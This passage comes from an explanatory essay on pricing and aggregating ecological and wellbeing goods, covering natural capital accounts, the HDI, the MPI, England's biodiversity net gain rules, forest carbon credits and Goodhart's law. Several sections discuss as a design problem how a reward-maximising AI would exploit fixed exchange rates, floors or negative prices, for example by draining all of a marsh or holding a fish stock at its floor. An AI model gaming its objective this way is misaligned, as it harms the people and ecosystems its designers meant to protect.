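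The UK's natural capital accounts contain another figure of £13,000, which is easy to confuse with the WELLBY. To value the health benefits of recreation, ONS uses an estimate of what the National Health Service spent to produce one extra year of full health, which was £13,000 in 2008 prices. The Treasury values the same year of health at £70,000, based on what people would pay for it. That is about four times as high after adjusting for inflation. The health benefits of recreation already make up nearly a third of the accounts' total asset value, so using the Treasury's figure would make this entry larger than the present total.

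### The case against pricing

Some philosophers argue that certain goods have no exchange rate for economists to discover. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a council is choosing between keeping a sacred grove and building a clinic on the site, and councillors can't say that either is better. If the two were equally good, adding £1,000 to the clinic's budget would settle the matter, but most people would think it doesn't. A single score can't represent incommensurable options, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

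The council still has to choose, but its choice doesn't seem to reveal a price, though an economist might say it does. Choosing the grove once shows what the council preferred that day, for reasons that may include a promise to the people who worship there. It doesn't commit the council to a rate for trading other groves for other clinics. Some respondents to contingent valuation surveys make a similar point by refusing to name any amount, and analysts often remove their answers as protests.

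Prices based on willingness to pay also depend on income. In 1995, economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in a poor country at about a tenth of that. Governments of poorer countries objected strongly. Economists can correct for income by giving more weight to a poor household's money. Suppose one household earns £20,000 and would pay £100 for cleaner air, and another earns £60,000 and would pay £300. Multiplying each amount by average income (£40,000) and dividing by the household's own income gives £200 for both. Choosing that correction is an ethical judgement about inequality.

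Money can also weaken other reasons for acting. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store, and about 51 per cent said yes. When they added yearly compensation to the question, support fell to about 25 per cent, apparently because residents began to see accepting the store as a sale rather than a civic duty. This is a stronger argument against paying people than against recording money values in ecosystem accounts, which involves no payment.

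The usual reply to these objections is that decision-makers treat unpriced goods as worthless. They sometimes do. For example, accounts that omit flood protection make draining a floodplain look more worthwhile than it is. But pricing a good doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will consider it. IPBES found that few valuation studies report any use in policy. Laws can also protect goods without pricing them, as a ban on draining marshes does. Pricing seems most defensible for small changes in replaceable services, such as a few degrees of cooling, and least defensible for a sacred grove or the last marsh in a district.

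### Exchange rates inside an objective

An AI developer can't avoid pricing goods by leaving money out of the reward. If the reward *R* depends on several goods, the system will trade good *i* for good *j* at the rate (∂*R*/∂*x*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*R*/∂*x*ⱼ), the reward from a little more of *i* divided by the reward from a little more of *j*. Suppose a developer gives 3 points for each hectare of marsh and 0.01 points for each visit to a park. The system will drain a hectare to gain anything over 300 visits, even if the developer never considered that trade. The Human Development Index likewise puts an unstated price, in income, on a year of life.

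A reward model trained on people's judgements also contains exchange rates, but they are harder to see. A developer can estimate them by describing two outcomes, changing one good in the second until the model gives both the same score, and repeating this for other goods and starting points. The rates will usually vary with the starting point. People affected by the system could then review a list of trades, such as one hectare for 300 visits, and object to particular ones. A floor changes the rate only at the minimum it sets, where no amount of another good can make up for a further loss.

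Prices that work in an account can fail in a reward, because accountants measure them for small changes and a capable program may make large ones. Draining one hectare of a 20-hectare marsh may hardly affect flooding, while draining the last few could flood a nearby town. If the reward is fixed at £2,000 per hectare for marsh and £3,000 for housing, the program will build on all 20 hectares, because the last hectare of marsh has the same price as the first. Researchers have begun to use fixed prices for types of land cover as a reward. A negative price is worse. The 2023 resource rent for water was negative, so a program paid that rent per litre would earn more by supplying less, and whether it had this incentive would depend on the bond market.

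## Weighting and combining dimensions without prices

The Human Development Index (HDI) contains no prices, but its formula implies that a year of life is worth a certain amount of income, and economists have argued for decades about that amount.

### From an average to a geometric mean

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) begins by rescaling each indicator between two fixed limits, as the accountants do for the condition of SEEALand's forest. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* give the limits for life expectancy as 20 and 85 years. Benin's life expectancy was 60.8 years in 2023, so it scores (60.8 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) = 0.628 for health. For education, UNDP averages two scores, one for the schooling adults have had and one for the schooling today's children can expect. For income per person, it takes logarithms before applying limits of $100 and $75,000, so each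 doubling of income adds about 0.1 to the score. Benin scores 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income.

Until 2010 UNDP combined the three scores with an arithmetic mean, which would give Benin 0.525. It now uses the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which gives 0.515. The difference is small because Benin's scores are fairly close. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.70 under the old formula and ∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.62 under the new one.

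UNDP wanted to end a system in which a point gained in one dimension always made up for a point lost in another. The geometric mean ends this one-for-one exchange, but like the arithmetic mean it is still compensatory, meaning that a gain in one dimension can offset a loss in another. Suppose two dimensions score 0.9 and a third scores 0.3. If the two strong scores rise to 1, the weak score could fall to 0.1 without lowering the arithmetic mean, or to about 0.24 without lowering the geometric mean.

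A score of zero is the exception, because it makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, points out that this can hide progress. If a country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 raised the first to 0.8, its index would stay at 0. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replies that zero should therefore mark a condition so bad that nothing else matters. A lack of formal schooling isn't that bad, since people who can't read may still live rich lives. Fleurbaey would start the schooling scale below zero years, to allow for what children learn at home.

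Fleurbaey also places both formulas in one family, in which a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another. The arithmetic mean corresponds to an infinitely large σ and the geometric mean to σ = 1. As σ approaches 0, the index approaches the lowest score. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the index falls from 0.70 with the arithmetic mean to 0.62 at σ = 1 and 0.54 at σ = ½. The right σ depends on how much balance between dimensions matters, so data about the country cannot determine it.

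### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, calculated what the new formula implied about the value of life. As Ravallion explained in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), the method is to ask how much extra income would keep a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The answer is the effect of one more year on the index divided by the effect of one more dollar. With the geometric mean, schooling cancels out and leaves

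value of a year = *Y* × ln(*Y* ÷ *Y*₀) ÷ (*L* − *L*₀)

where *Y* is income per person, *L* is life expectancy, and *Y*₀ and *L*₀ are their lower limits. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of about 47, and the lower limits at the time were $163 and 20 years. The formula gives 176 × 0.077 ÷ 27, or about 50 cents.

Ravallion (2011) reports in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that the index (HDI) implicitly valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while average incomes differed by a factor of 460. Zimbabwe could have raised its HDI with a policy that added 52 cents a year to each person's income and cut life expectancy by a year.

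The figure is so low because Zimbabwe's income barely exceeded the lower limit, which UNDP had taken from Zimbabwe's income in 2008. The country's income score was therefore close to zero, and when a score is that low, a tiny gain in it raises a geometric mean sharply. UNDP replaced the limits in 2014 and set the lower limit for income at $100, according to *Augmented Human Development*. With that limit, the same data for Zimbabwe give about $3.70, so this technical change raised the implied value of a year of life sevenfold.

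The gap between countries has since narrowed but not closed. Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov calculated in *A Simple Measure of Human Development* (2018) that an extra year of life offset an income loss of 9.3 per cent in Austria and 6.2 per cent in Haiti. Under the old arithmetic mean, it offset about 10 per cent everywhere, which was still far more dollars in a rich country than in a poor one.

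Francisco Rodríguez, who headed research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the new formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the index measures capabilities, not what people's lives are worth. An extra dollar greatly increases what a poor person can do but hardly changes what a rich person can do, so it takes thousands of dollars in a rich country to match what a year of life adds. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that this explains only part of the gap between rich and poor countries, because the new formula had also reduced the weight on life expectancy in poor countries. He added that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could hardly call trade-offs irrelevant.

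Fleurbaey offers a stronger defence. Anyone would rather spend an extra year of life in comfort than in poverty, so it is reasonable for an extra year of life expectancy to add less to a poor country's score. Saving lives there can still be more urgent, because a fair global objective would give priority to the worst-off countries. UNDP publishes a score for each country but no such objective.

This defence fails if countries' scores are added together. Two countries with equal populations might both score 0.6 for health, while one scores 0.9 on the other two dimensions and the other scores 0.3. The same small improvement in health would add about twice as much to the richer country's HDI. A program designed to maximise the sum of the two scores would therefore improve health there first, if the cost were the same. Anand would return to the arithmetic mean, under which the improvement counts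 equally in both countries.

Ravallion preferred an index by Satya Chakravarty, which applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then averages the results. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that this index produces more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings of countries. Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) combine poverty and mortality using one stated parameter for how bad being poor is compared with being dead, so readers can at least see the trade-off and dispute it.

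Ghislandi and colleagues avoid trade-offs between dimensions by measuring only how long people live. Their indicator correlates at 0.93 with the HDI across countries, but those countries weren't trying to maximise the indicator. An AI rewarded only for longer lives would have no reason to keep a school open unless the school helped people live longer.

Combining dimensions also requires deciding who should choose the weights. Fleurbaey would ask people how they would trade longevity, schooling and income, and would let their answers differ. How much priority the worst-off should get is a separate ethical question, which he thinks needs public deliberation. An AI system could likewise let a user decide how much her career matters compared with her friendships, but not how much her interests matter compared with her neighbour's. Proposals to reward AI for widening people's options also need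 a rule for adding up those options across people.

### Counting people who fall short

The HDI uses national averages, so it can hide large differences between people. UNDP publishes a version adjusted for inequality, which lowers Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. But the data on health, schooling and income come from separate sources, so this version doesn't show whether the same people are behind on all three.

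The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which UNDP publishes with researchers at Oxford, uses surveys that cover every indicator for the same household. Its method, by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, has five steps:

1. Choose indicators and set a deprivation cutoff for each. The MPI has ten. For example, a household is deprived in schooling if none of its members has completed six years.
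2. Give each indicator a weight. Health, education and living standards each count for a third. Health and education have two indicators each, worth 1/6, and living standards have six, worth 1/18.
3. Add up the weights of each person's deprivations to get a score from 0 to 1.
4. Set a poverty cutoff. People who score 1/3 or more count as poor, and the method ignores everyone else's deprivations.
5. Multiply the headcount, which is the share of people who are poor, by the intensity, which is the average score among the poor.

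The next table applies these steps to five imaginary people from different households.

| Person | Deprivations in the household | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Years of schooling, school attendance, cooking fuel, sanitation | 8/18 | Yes |
| Bilal | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing | 5/18 | No |
| Carla | Nutrition, cooking fuel, sanitation, electricity | 6/18 | Yes |
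| Daud | Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling, school attendance, cooking fuel | 13/18 | Yes |
| Esi | None | 0 | No |

Three of the five are poor, so the headcount is 0.6. Their average score is (8 + 6 + 13) ÷ (3 × 18) = 0.5, and the index is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

Because the index multiplies the headcount by intensity, it registers help to Daud even if he stays poor, which the headcount alone would not. But the poverty cutoff creates an odd incentive to help poor people near the cutoff before those who are worse off. Suppose a program has one clean stove to give away. If Carla gets it, her score drops to 5/18, she no longer counts as poor, and the index falls from 0.30 to 0.23. If Daud gets it, the index falls only to 0.29, although he is much worse off. If Bilal gets it, the index does not change.

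The MPI also ignores any change above a deprivation cutoff. The index would stay the same if Esi's children went to university, or if the most educated person in her household had six years of schooling instead of twelve. That makes sense for a measure of poverty, but the MPI would be inadequate as a complete objective, because a program could let most people's lives get worse as long as they stayed above the cutoffs.

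UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* counts 1.2 billion people as poor, or 18.9 per cent of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers. *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (UNDP, 2026) reports that the number was 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, the first rise since the index began in 2010, although 33 countries had at least halved poverty in under 15 years. Population growth contributed to the rise, according to The Straits Times's *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). The number of poor people can rise while their share of the population falls, so an objective has to specify which one it uses.

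### Four rules for one marsh

Suppose a council compares four plans to build homes on a marsh and scores each from 0 to 1 on housing, residents' health and the condition of the marsh.

| Plan | Housing | Health | Marsh | Equal weighted sum | Geometric mean | Floor of 0.5 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large estate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.61 | Fails |
| Medium estate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.66 | Fails |
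| Small estate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Passes |
| Scattered houses | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | Passes |

A weighted sum, the form that Ruan and colleagues use for total flourishing, favours the large estate. It trades one dimension for another at a fixed rate, so a program that maximises it will keep building as long as housing and health together gain more than a point for each point the marsh loses.

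With a geometric mean, the medium estate scores highest. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of chatbots, also combines its dimensions this way. A program using this mean would need larger gains elsewhere to offset each further loss as the marsh shrank, but a large enough gain could still offset it. If a new plan raised housing and health to 1, it would match the small estate's score even with the marsh at 0.27.

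The geometric mean also depends heavily on where zero is set. If ecologists decided that a marsh scoring 0.2 had stopped working, the council might rescale the marsh scores so that 0.2 became 0. The medium estate would then score 0.56 and the small estate 0.60, reversing their ranking even though the plans had not changed.

Floors rule out the large and medium estates, and either formula then picks the small one. But a program that scores higher for building will push the marsh down to exactly 0.5. If measurements can be wrong by 0.05, the true value may be 0.45, so the council should set the floor higher than the level it needs. Floors can also conflict. If the council required at least 0.75 for housing as well, none of the four plans would pass, and the program would need a rule for which floor to relax.

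A dashboard shows the three scores without combining them. It rules out only the scattered houses, because the small estate scores at least as well on everything and better on housing and the marsh. People still have to choose among the other three plans, but they can see what they would give up with each one.

A combined score can hide differences in its components. Sen, in a passage that Anand quotes, called it "a great mistake to cram more and more considerations into one number". UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* found that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025. In Benin, a rise of that size could mean three more months of life expectancy or 2 per cent more income. The same report introduced a Nature Relationship Index, on which countries with low human development score 0.62 and those with very high human development score 0.61. Yet people in poorer countries tend to live closer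 to nature and their economies do less damage, while richer countries emit more but protect habitats better, according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026). The two groups need different policies despite their nearly equal scores.

A program cannot maximise a dashboard of separate indicators, though. It can discard plans that are worse in every respect, or find several good plans with different strengths. To reward it for choosing one of them, a developer needs a formula, which again sets how much of a gain in one dimension makes up for a loss in another.

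### Strong sustainability and critical natural capital

Economists have similarly argued about whether machines and roads can replace forests and fisheries. Under weak sustainability, a country's development is sustainable as long as its total capital doesn't shrink, so the country may run down its natural resources if it invests the proceeds. In 1977 John Hartwick showed that this policy can keep consumption constant even while a resource runs out. The result depends on how easily other capital can replace the resource, which economists again measure with an elasticity of substitution. Femia, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues explain in their issue paper on natural capital that if this elasticity is above one, production can continue with almost none of the resource left.

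The ecological economist Herman Daly argued for strong sustainability, which holds that nature and produced capital often can't replace each other. For example, more fishing boats are no use when there are no fish. On this view, people shouldn't harvest a renewable resource faster than it regrows, or produce waste faster than ecosystems can absorb it. Critical natural capital is the part of nature that meets fundamental needs and has to stay above a minimum level, however much the economy grows.

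This floor works only in physical units. Femia and colleagues note that measuring natural capital in money implies weak sustainability. If a government set a floor on the total money value of its ecosystems, a rise in timber prices could make up for a drained marsh. The government would need separate floors for the marsh, the fish stock and anything else without a substitute.

The critical level is hard to find. Suppose biologists think a fish stock will collapse below a threshold somewhere between 200 and 300 tonnes. A program rewarded for its catch, with a floor of 250 tonnes, may hold the stock at 250 year after year. If the true threshold is 280, the fishery collapses. A floor of 300 or more would reduce the catch each year but prevent that collapse. Applying such caution to every hedge and pond would stop most building, so the argument for floors is strongest where a loss would be serious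 and hard to reverse.

### When two options stay unranked

From *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) to *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argued that people can often make good decisions without ranking every option. If one option ranks higher than another under every set of weights that reasonable people would defend, nobody needs to settle the exact weights to choose between them.

In the marsh example, suppose residents would give the marsh between 30 and 45 per cent of the weight and split the rest equally between housing and health. All of them then prefer the medium estate to the small one. They disagree only about the large and medium estates, because the large one scores higher if the marsh gets less than 40 per cent. The council can drop the small estate and concentrate on the other two. In Sen's view, leaving those two unranked is more honest than inventing a precise weight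 to separate them.

An agent can still act when its objective doesn't rank two options. Sen illustrated this with the old story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Eating either haystack would be better than starving, so the donkey should eat one of them. Likewise, an agent may choose any option that isn't ranked below another.

This is safe for a single decision, but an agent that makes several in a row also has to remember what it gave up. Using only the dashboard, it could replace the small estate with the large one, since neither beats the other, and later replace the large estate with the scattered houses for the same reason. It would then have a worse plan than it started with. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up would prevent this.

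The agent could instead ask the council, or choose the plan that is easier to change later. The council can enlarge a medium estate, but it can't quickly restore a drained marsh. However, families stay in overcrowded homes while the agent waits, and an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day can't ask about all of them.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to leave options like the sacred grove and the clinic unranked, because a single score can only rank two plans or treat them as equal. A developer could reward the system for presenting both plans to the council whenever the accepted weights rank them differently.

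## Rewarding the score: how people respond to ecological and wellbeing metrics

Since February 2024, most developers in England have had to raise an ecological score to build. A policy called biodiversity net gain (BNG) requires them to show that the habitats on and around a site will be worth at least 10 per cent more "biodiversity units" after the project than before it, and to maintain the gain for at least 30 years. Developers who fall short can buy units from landowners who create habitat elsewhere. The policy turns a way of scoring habitats into a target with financial consequences, and ecologists have begun to study how people respond.

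Such a reward can go wrong in three ways. The score may favour the wrong habitats even when everyone applies it honestly. The people who measure the habitats may have enough discretion to choose the score. Or developers may never deliver the habitats they promised. The first failure needs a better formula, the second needs more consistent assessors, and the third needs more inspections.

### From a wheat field to a wood

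Defra, the government's environment department, explains the scoring in *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024). For a habitat that already exists,

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Area is in hectares. Distinctiveness depends on habitat type and runs from 0 for tarmac to 8 for the rarest habitats. Condition runs from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and cropland always gets 1. Strategic significance is usually 1, but rises to 1.15 if a new habitat fits the local plan for nature.

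Penalties also apply to habitat that a landowner has yet to create. The difficulty penalty multiplies the units by 1 for easy habitats and by 0.67, 0.33 or 0.1 for harder ones. The time penalty takes off 3.5 per cent for each year until the habitat reaches its target condition, so a 15-year wait multiplies the units by 0.965¹⁵, or 0.586. Habitat created far from the development can lose up to half its units.

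A hectare of wheat is worth 2 × 1 = 2 units. Suppose a landowner replaces it with lowland mixed deciduous woodland, a high-priority native habitat. *Can we trust BNG for woodland?* (Stuart, Gall and colleagues, 2025) gives the official values as 6 for distinctiveness, 0.33 for difficulty and 0.32 for a wait of more than 30 years. In moderate condition, which scores 2, the new woodland is worth 6 × 2 × 0.33 × 0.32 = 1.27 units, so planting it loses 0.73 units per hectare.

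The next table compares this wood with three other habitats that could replace the wheat, all in moderate condition. The grassland values come from the Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025).

| New habitat | Units before penalties | Difficulty | Time | Units per hectare | Change from wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral grassland | 8 | 1 | 0.84 | 6.69 | +4.69 |
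| Ordinary broadleaved woodland | 8 | 1 | 0.59 | 4.69 | +2.69 |
| Lowland chalk or limestone grassland | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 2.77 | +0.77 |
| Lowland mixed deciduous woodland | 12 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.27 | −0.73 |

The penalties reverse the ranking. Even 1.27 units is generous because, as Stuart and colleagues explain, a new wood of this type can reach moderate condition only if the site already has veteran trees.

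### Which habitats earn units

*An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats of national importance* (Miles, Duffus and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is a general pattern. It calculates the units for 131 possible outcomes from each of two common starting points, cropland and farm grassland in poor condition. The outcomes cover 46 types of woodland, wetland, scrub and grassland at up to three levels of condition. Units fell in 54 of the 131 outcomes from cropland and 45 of those from poor grassland. Without the difficulty and time penalties, 91 of those 99 losses would have been gains. Grassland and scrub outcomes gained units more often than woodland and wetland outcomes.

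How well the habitat gains match national priorities depends on how the government defines those priorities. England has a legal target to create or restore 500,000 hectares of wildlife-rich habitat, and habitats that count towards it were slightly more common among the gains than among the losses. Miles and colleagues found no clear difference between gains and losses for habitats on a stricter official list of conservation priorities. Habitats with the highest distinctiveness scores were less common among the gains than among the losses.

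Landowners can reduce the time penalty by starting work before they sell the units. A five-year head start would turn just over half of the losses from cropland into gains, but grassland and scrub would still do better than woodland and wetland.

Miles and colleagues counted units rather than profits because sellers do not publish their prices or costs, so a rare habitat might still sell for enough to make up for its low score. So far, though, the market looks much as the formula would suggest. Neutral grassland makes up almost half of the area that landowners have promised away from development sites. Stuart and colleagues found that woodland made up 380 of the 2,819 hectares on the official register in June 2025, and most of that was existing woodland that owners planned to improve. The equations in Natural England's *The Biodiversity Metric 4.0 Technical Annex 2* (2023) help explain this,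 because they apply the penalties to the whole value of a new wood but only to the increase for an existing one.

Other nature markets have similar problems. Miles and colleagues describe American rules that give credit for a whole stretch of stream when someone removes a barrier from it. Most of the benefit may be close to the barrier, so landowners may get too much credit without breaking any rule.

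### The same penalties protect old woods

The penalties that discourage planting woodland also discourage felling it. Existing woodland incurs no penalty, so a hectare of lowland mixed deciduous woodland in moderate condition counts as 12 units. Stuart and colleagues calculate that a developer who destroyed it would have to plant almost 10 hectares of the same type on cropland to replace those units. Ancient woodland is outside the calculation, and developers have to agree separate compensation for it.

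Miles and colleagues conclude that the metric works well as a deterrent. They cite councils that adopted the policy early, where developers mainly cleared cropland and degraded pasture. This supports their conclusion but doesn't settle it, because most of the undeveloped land that housebuilders used before the policy was also farmland.

Reducing the penalties for everyone would therefore encourage landowners to plant woods, but it would also make it cheaper to destroy existing ones. Miles and colleagues suggest relaxing the difficulty penalty only where the soil and other conditions suit the habitat, while still requiring developers to replace lost habitat with a much larger area. This would make the metric more complicated and give assessors another judgement to make.

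### Do more units mean more wildlife?

Even if the metric ranked habitats perfectly, its units might not track wildlife. *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared habitat scores at 24 sites with records of plants, birds and butterflies. Each additional unit was associated with about 1 per cent more plant species. The scores did not correlate with any bird or butterfly measure, including the number of species and the number of threatened species.

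The researchers compared existing habitats without following any over time, so the results cannot show what happens when landowners try to raise the score. There is reason to expect some harm to insects. According to the Royal Society, assessors can rate a habitat as poor because it has tall plants such as thistles or large patches of bare earth, although pollinating insects depend on such features. A land manager who removed them could gain units while harming bees. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes this kind of competition between a rewarded good and an omitted one.

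### When ecologists score the same meadow differently

The condition score depends on judgement. An ecologist checks a habitat against a list of criteria, including whether it is a good example of its type. In *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons*, Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues (2025) showed photographs and videos of four habitats to 155 ecologists who did this work or were likely to. For three of the four, participants were much better at recognising poor condition than good. Only 53 per cent rated neutral grassland in good condition as good or moderate. Experience and training made no clear difference.

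Field surveys may be more consistent than an online test. Participants usually answered "don't know" because they wanted better pictures or a site visit. The experts who supplied the researchers' "correct" answers disagreed about one of the habitats.

The researchers then simulated 10,000 parcels of land, each surveyed twice, and found that such errors raise the average recorded gain. Suppose a meadow stays in good condition, and each survey has a 50 per cent chance of scoring it 3, a 25 per cent chance of 2 and a 25 per cent chance of 1. A meadow recorded as going from 1 to 3 gains 200 per cent, while one recorded as going from 3 to 1 loses only 67 per cent. Over many such meadows, the average recorded gain is about 22 per cent, although their condition has not changed. Using error rates from the online test, Salamanca Leon and colleagues found that two types of grassland that stayed in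 good condition could show an average gain of more than 10 per cent.

This bias comes from averaging percentages. If the government added up the units for all the meadows before calculating the change, the errors would roughly cancel out. But the law applies the 10 per cent rule to each development separately, so some developers will pass because of an error.

An error in the first survey also changes how much a developer owes. A hectare of neutral grassland in good condition is worth 4 × 3 = 12 units, so a developer who clears it must provide 13.2 units. If the ecologist mistakenly records its condition as moderate, the figures fall to 8 and 8.8, and the developer owes a third less. The online test suggests that this kind of error is common for grassland, and it can happen without cheating.

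Some people may also cheat, since developers usually choose and pay the ecologist. The Royal Society warns that developers could benefit from deliberate misclassification, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. To deter developers from wrecking a habitat before the survey, the rules already require them to use a cleared site's earlier habitat as the starting point. Felled woodland counts as a highly distinctive habitat in good condition, so felling a wood in poor condition before the survey increases the developer's bill.

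### Promised hedges and missing hedges

Councils approve a development based on predicted units, years before the habitat matures, so the policy depends on somebody checking later. Duffus (2025) explains in *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview* that habitats created away from the development need a legal agreement and appear on a public register. Habitats on the development site need an agreement only if the gain is significant, and smaller gains may not be recorded. Yet Miles and colleagues cite estimates that developers will deliver more than 90 per cent of new habitat on site, where it is harder for outsiders to check.

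The register also shows weak demand. Landowners had sold less than 2 per cent of the registered land by June 2025, and by September they had registered 112 projects covering more than 4,000 hectares. Duffus says this is partly because large developments can often reach 10 per cent on their own sites by replacing a large area of low-scoring habitat with a small, high-scoring one. Among the early adopters, developers' plans reduced the total area of green space outside urban habitats by 34 per cent. That could be worthwhile if the smaller habitats turn out as planned, but only 4 per cent of councils said in 2022 that they had adequate resources for the policy.

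The most detailed field evidence comes from estates planned before BNG became compulsory. For *Lost Nature* (2024), a study for the campaign group Wild Justice, a team including Kiera Chapman and Malcolm Tait visited 42 new housing developments and found 53 per cent of the features that developers had promised to councils. Almost half of the hedges were missing, as were 83 per cent of the gaps in fences for hedgehogs. These figures are a warning for BNG rather than a measure of its performance, because its rules are stronger than those the estates faced. Better habitat scores would not have helped, because the missing hedges had been promised but never planted.

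### The exemptions of 2026

People can also respond to a metric by avoiding it. When BNG began, small self-build projects were exempt. Defra's *Government response and summary of responses* of April 2026 reports that some people it consulted suspected abuse of this exemption, pointing out that claims for it almost doubled in the five months after BNG became compulsory. Defra decided to abolish the exemption.

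At the same time, Defra introduced a much broader exemption for sites of 0.2 hectares or less, unless the work affects priority habitat. It took effect on 6 August 2026, according to FarmingUK's *Smaller farm buildings to escape mandatory BNG assessments* (2026). Defra argues that small developers faced disproportionate costs, and expects about half of the residential permissions previously covered to become exempt. Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026), a campaign group's analysis of 505 developers' plans, also puts the share of exempt sites at roughly half. But because these sites are small, Defra estimates that the number of existing habitat units developers compensate for will fall by only about 12 per cent. The threshold also gives a developer with a 0.21-hectare site a reason to redraw the plan to qualify for the exemption.

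The government announced another exemption in the Budget of 28 October 2026, for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares, according to RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026). The RSPB, a bird conservation charity, objects that some of these sites are rich in wildlife, and gives the example of a former oil refinery at Canvey Wick that is now home to 3,200 species.

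In August 2026 the government also told councils not to require gains above 10 per cent in their local plans. It has since clarified that councils still have the power to require more, according to *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government*, a statement by the Lifescape Project, a conservation charity that had threatened legal action.

### Forest carbon and a baseline nobody can see

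BNG at least starts from a habitat that an ecologist can visit, whereas forest carbon projects start from a forecast. A project owner estimates how much forest would disappear without protection, and earns credits for the difference between that baseline and the actual loss. Companies buy the credits to offset their own emissions. If the owner predicts a loss of 1,000 hectares and the forest loses 400, the owner can sell credits for 600 hectares. But if only 450 hectares would have disappeared without the project, it saved 50 hectares, and the credits for the other 550 represent no avoided loss.

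In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Thales West and colleagues tested 26 such projects in six countries. They compared each forest with a weighted combination of unprotected areas that had a similar history of deforestation. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Public documents for 18 of the 26 projects showed that their owners expected to generate a total of 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of these, or 6 per cent, corresponded to real reductions in emissions.

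Edward Mitchard and colleagues published a rebuttal later that year, arguing that the comparison areas differed too much from the projects and that the satellite maps behind the analysis were unreliable for some types of forest. Several of them worked for companies in the carbon market, which is a reason for caution but does not refute their arguments. An earlier study by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) was also more favourable to the projects. It found that deforestation across 40 projects was 47 per cent lower in the first five years than in similar unprotected forest.

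The exact figure of 6 per cent is therefore uncertain, but the favourable study does not show that the credits were sound. A project can halve deforestation and still sell far too many credits if its baseline was several times too high. In late 2023 Verra, the organisation that certified most of these credits, adopted a method that sets baselines from regional deforestation data instead of letting project owners choose them.

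### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, using measures such as the time and cost of registering one. Its last edition covered 190 economies. Governments took the rankings seriously. In 2012 Russia's president ordered officials to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and Russia reached 28th in the 2020 edition.

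Some of the reforms behind such rises did save companies time. But the report mostly measured what the law required, which in many countries differs from what happens in practice. In 2015, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the report's waiting times with those in surveys of firms and found that they were barely correlated. A government could therefore climb the rankings by rewriting its rules while companies noticed little change.

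The rankings ended because of a problem inside the bank. In 2020 it found irregularities in the data for four countries, including China, which should have ranked 85th instead of 78th in the 2018 edition. A law firm hired by the bank reported in 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's result while the bank was asking member countries for more capital. The most senior official the law firm criticised rejected the findings. The bank discontinued the rankings in September 2021. Their replacement, *Business Ready*, draws on surveys of firms as well as written rules.

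### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These cases all loosely fit Goodhart's law, but they work in different ways. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest errors | Condition scores for meadows |
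| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in the extreme ones that optimisation produces | Neutral grassland on field after field |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal tend to occur together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Rewriting business rules to climb a ranking |
| Adversarial | People with other goals learn to produce high scores | Inflated baselines for forest carbon |

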